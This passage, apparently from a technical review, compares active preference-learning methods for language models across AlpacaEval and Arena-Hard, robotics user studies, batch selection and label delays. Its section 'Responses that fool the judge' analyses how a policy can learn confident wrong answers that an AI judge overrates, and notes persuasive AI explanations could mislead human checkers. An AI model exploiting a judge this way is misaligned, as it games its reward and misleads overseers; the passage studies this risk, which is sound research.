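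A second outside test was less favourable. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for length and formatting, the 8-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 29.7% | 17.0% |
| Passive online DPO | 40.5% | 17.7% |
| SEA | 44.4% | 15.8% |
| AERO | 44.4% | 17.2% |

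Each Arena-Hard score is uncertain by one to two points, so the scores don't clearly distinguish the methods from one another or from the starting model. SEA and AERO needed fewer labels to reach a given AlpacaEval score, but no method clearly improved on Arena-Hard, so label savings can't be measured there. The two benchmarks use different prompts and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

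It is also uncertain how well an AI judge stands in for people. The judge in Melikidze and colleagues' study agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval data, though some of the disagreement must come from people disagreeing with one another. The study also tried labels from a reward model that scored much higher than the judge on RewardBench 2 (0.839 vs. 0.744), and the models trained on those labels were significantly worse. A judge's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether its labels are good for training.

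### Tests with people

The closest tests with human annotators come from robotics. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, asked ten people to compare pairs of robot movements, with 150 comparisons in each of two tasks: driving, and tossing an object into a basket. The algorithm chose the pairs in batches of ten. After about 70 comparisons it had learned to drive safely and sensibly, and in the tossing task it learned which basket each person preferred.

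This shows that active selection can work with real, inconsistent answers, but not how many labels it saves, because no participants answered randomly chosen questions. The comparison with random questions used simulated users who never made mistakes. The rewards were also much simpler than those for text, since each was a weighted sum of three to six known features.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, an earlier study with the same first author, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out that the question whose answer a robot is least sure of may be one that the person can't answer either. They chose questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward. In simulations and a user study, people found these questions easier and the robot learned faster.

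The information gain is 0.32 bits for a pair of responses whose reward gap the three ensemble members put at +2, 0 and −2. It is zero for a pair where all three put the gap at 0, because knowing the reward wouldn't make the annotator's answer any more predictable. Infomax also gives the second pair a value of zero, so it has some of the same protection. But neither measure accounts for the annotator's time. Two long responses with different reasoning may be informative but take ten times as long to compare as two short ones, in which case counting labels would overstate the money saved.

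### Labels that arrive in large batches

Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 labels, so collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds. If annotators needed an hour to return each batch, collection would take 13 days without a break, and if they needed a day, it would take more than ten months. Human annotation therefore usually calls for larger batches, which have two drawbacks.

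The pairs in a batch may repeat one another, because the learner picks them all before it sees any of the labels. Biyik and colleagues compared six ways to choose a batch in five simulated robot tasks. Simply taking the most informative questions ranked last overall. The best method in four tasks used a determinantal point process, which favours sets of questions that are both informative and different from one another. For two questions with informativeness $q_i$ and $q_j$ and a similarity $S_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, a simple version of its score is

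$$q_i^2\, q_j^2\,\big(1 - S_{ij}^2\big).$$

Suppose the first question has an informativeness of 1. A near-copy with the same informativeness and a similarity of 0.95 gives a score of 0.10. A question half as informative with a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.25, so the method chooses the less similar question.

In the language-model studies, each pair in a batch belongs to a different prompt, so exact repeats are unlikely, but many of the pairs could still test the same thing, such as whether the judge prefers longer answers. The elliptical bonus offers a simple way to avoid this, because its matrix $V$ depends on the pairs and not on their labels, and the learner can update it as soon as it picks a pair. With $\lambda = 1$, picking a pair that differs by 1 in an untested feature lowers the bonus of the next such pair from 1 to 0.71. Infomax can't do this, because its scores don't change until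 the ensemble trains on the labels.

The second drawback is that the policy and the uncertainty estimates fall out of date while the annotators work. Liu and colleagues argue that this wastes some of the labels when they are collected in a few large batches. Asghari and colleagues write that periodic retraining helps more when it is more frequent, although that concerns how recent the responses are rather than how the learner picks pairs. The delay should matter less in Melikidze and colleagues' system, where other models write the candidates and only the ensemble's scores become outdated.

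Theory suggests that a learner doesn't need feedback in every round. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such frequent feedback impractical and proposes an algorithm that updates only occasionally, with guarantees on its regret. Wu and Liu's simulations with delayed feedback also suggest this. But the language-model studies haven't varied the delay alone, so nobody knows how much of the saving would remain if labels took several days to arrive.

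### Responses that fool the judge

A rule that selects responses with a high possible reward may also select responses that the judge overrates. Suppose the policy writes a confident but wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge favors confident answers. The chance of getting at least one such answer is 0.2% with two random responses, 1.6% with 16 candidates, and 9.5% with 100. If the ensemble rates the answer highly or disagrees about it, the selection rule will probably send it to the judge. The policy then trains on the judge's verdict and writes more answers like it.

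The usual reply, that labelling these responses corrects the learner's mistakes, is right if the mistakes are in its reward model. If the ensemble overrates an answer and the judge doesn't, the answer loses comparisons it was expected to win, and training lowers its estimated reward. With a passive learner, the error might not show up until the policy was already writing such answers often.

The reply fails when the judge is wrong. If the judge overrates an answer's reward by 2, that answer wins 88% of its comparisons with responses that are really just as good. With more labels, the ensemble's members come to agree on the inflated reward, so their disagreement won't reveal the error. Someone would need a different judge to find it.

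There is little direct evidence that active selection makes this worse. The collapse into empty responses that Oh and colleagues describe shows a danger of online training in general. Exploration bonuses made answers slightly longer in Chen and colleagues' tests. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the final answers from SEA and AERO were 7% to 8% longer than those from passive training with Qwen, but 8% to 9% shorter with the small Llama model and slightly shorter with the large one. So answers did not consistently get longer. Length is the easiest bias to measure, and judges may have others that these tests would miss.

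Replacing the AI judge with people wouldn't remove the risk. Asghari and colleagues expect that as AI systems improve, their responses will become too complex for people to compare unaided. They suggest having an AI system help, for example by explaining why one response is better and having a person check the explanation. This would make each label more expensive, which strengthens the case for choosing pairs carefully. However, a persuasive explanation could also mislead the person checking it.
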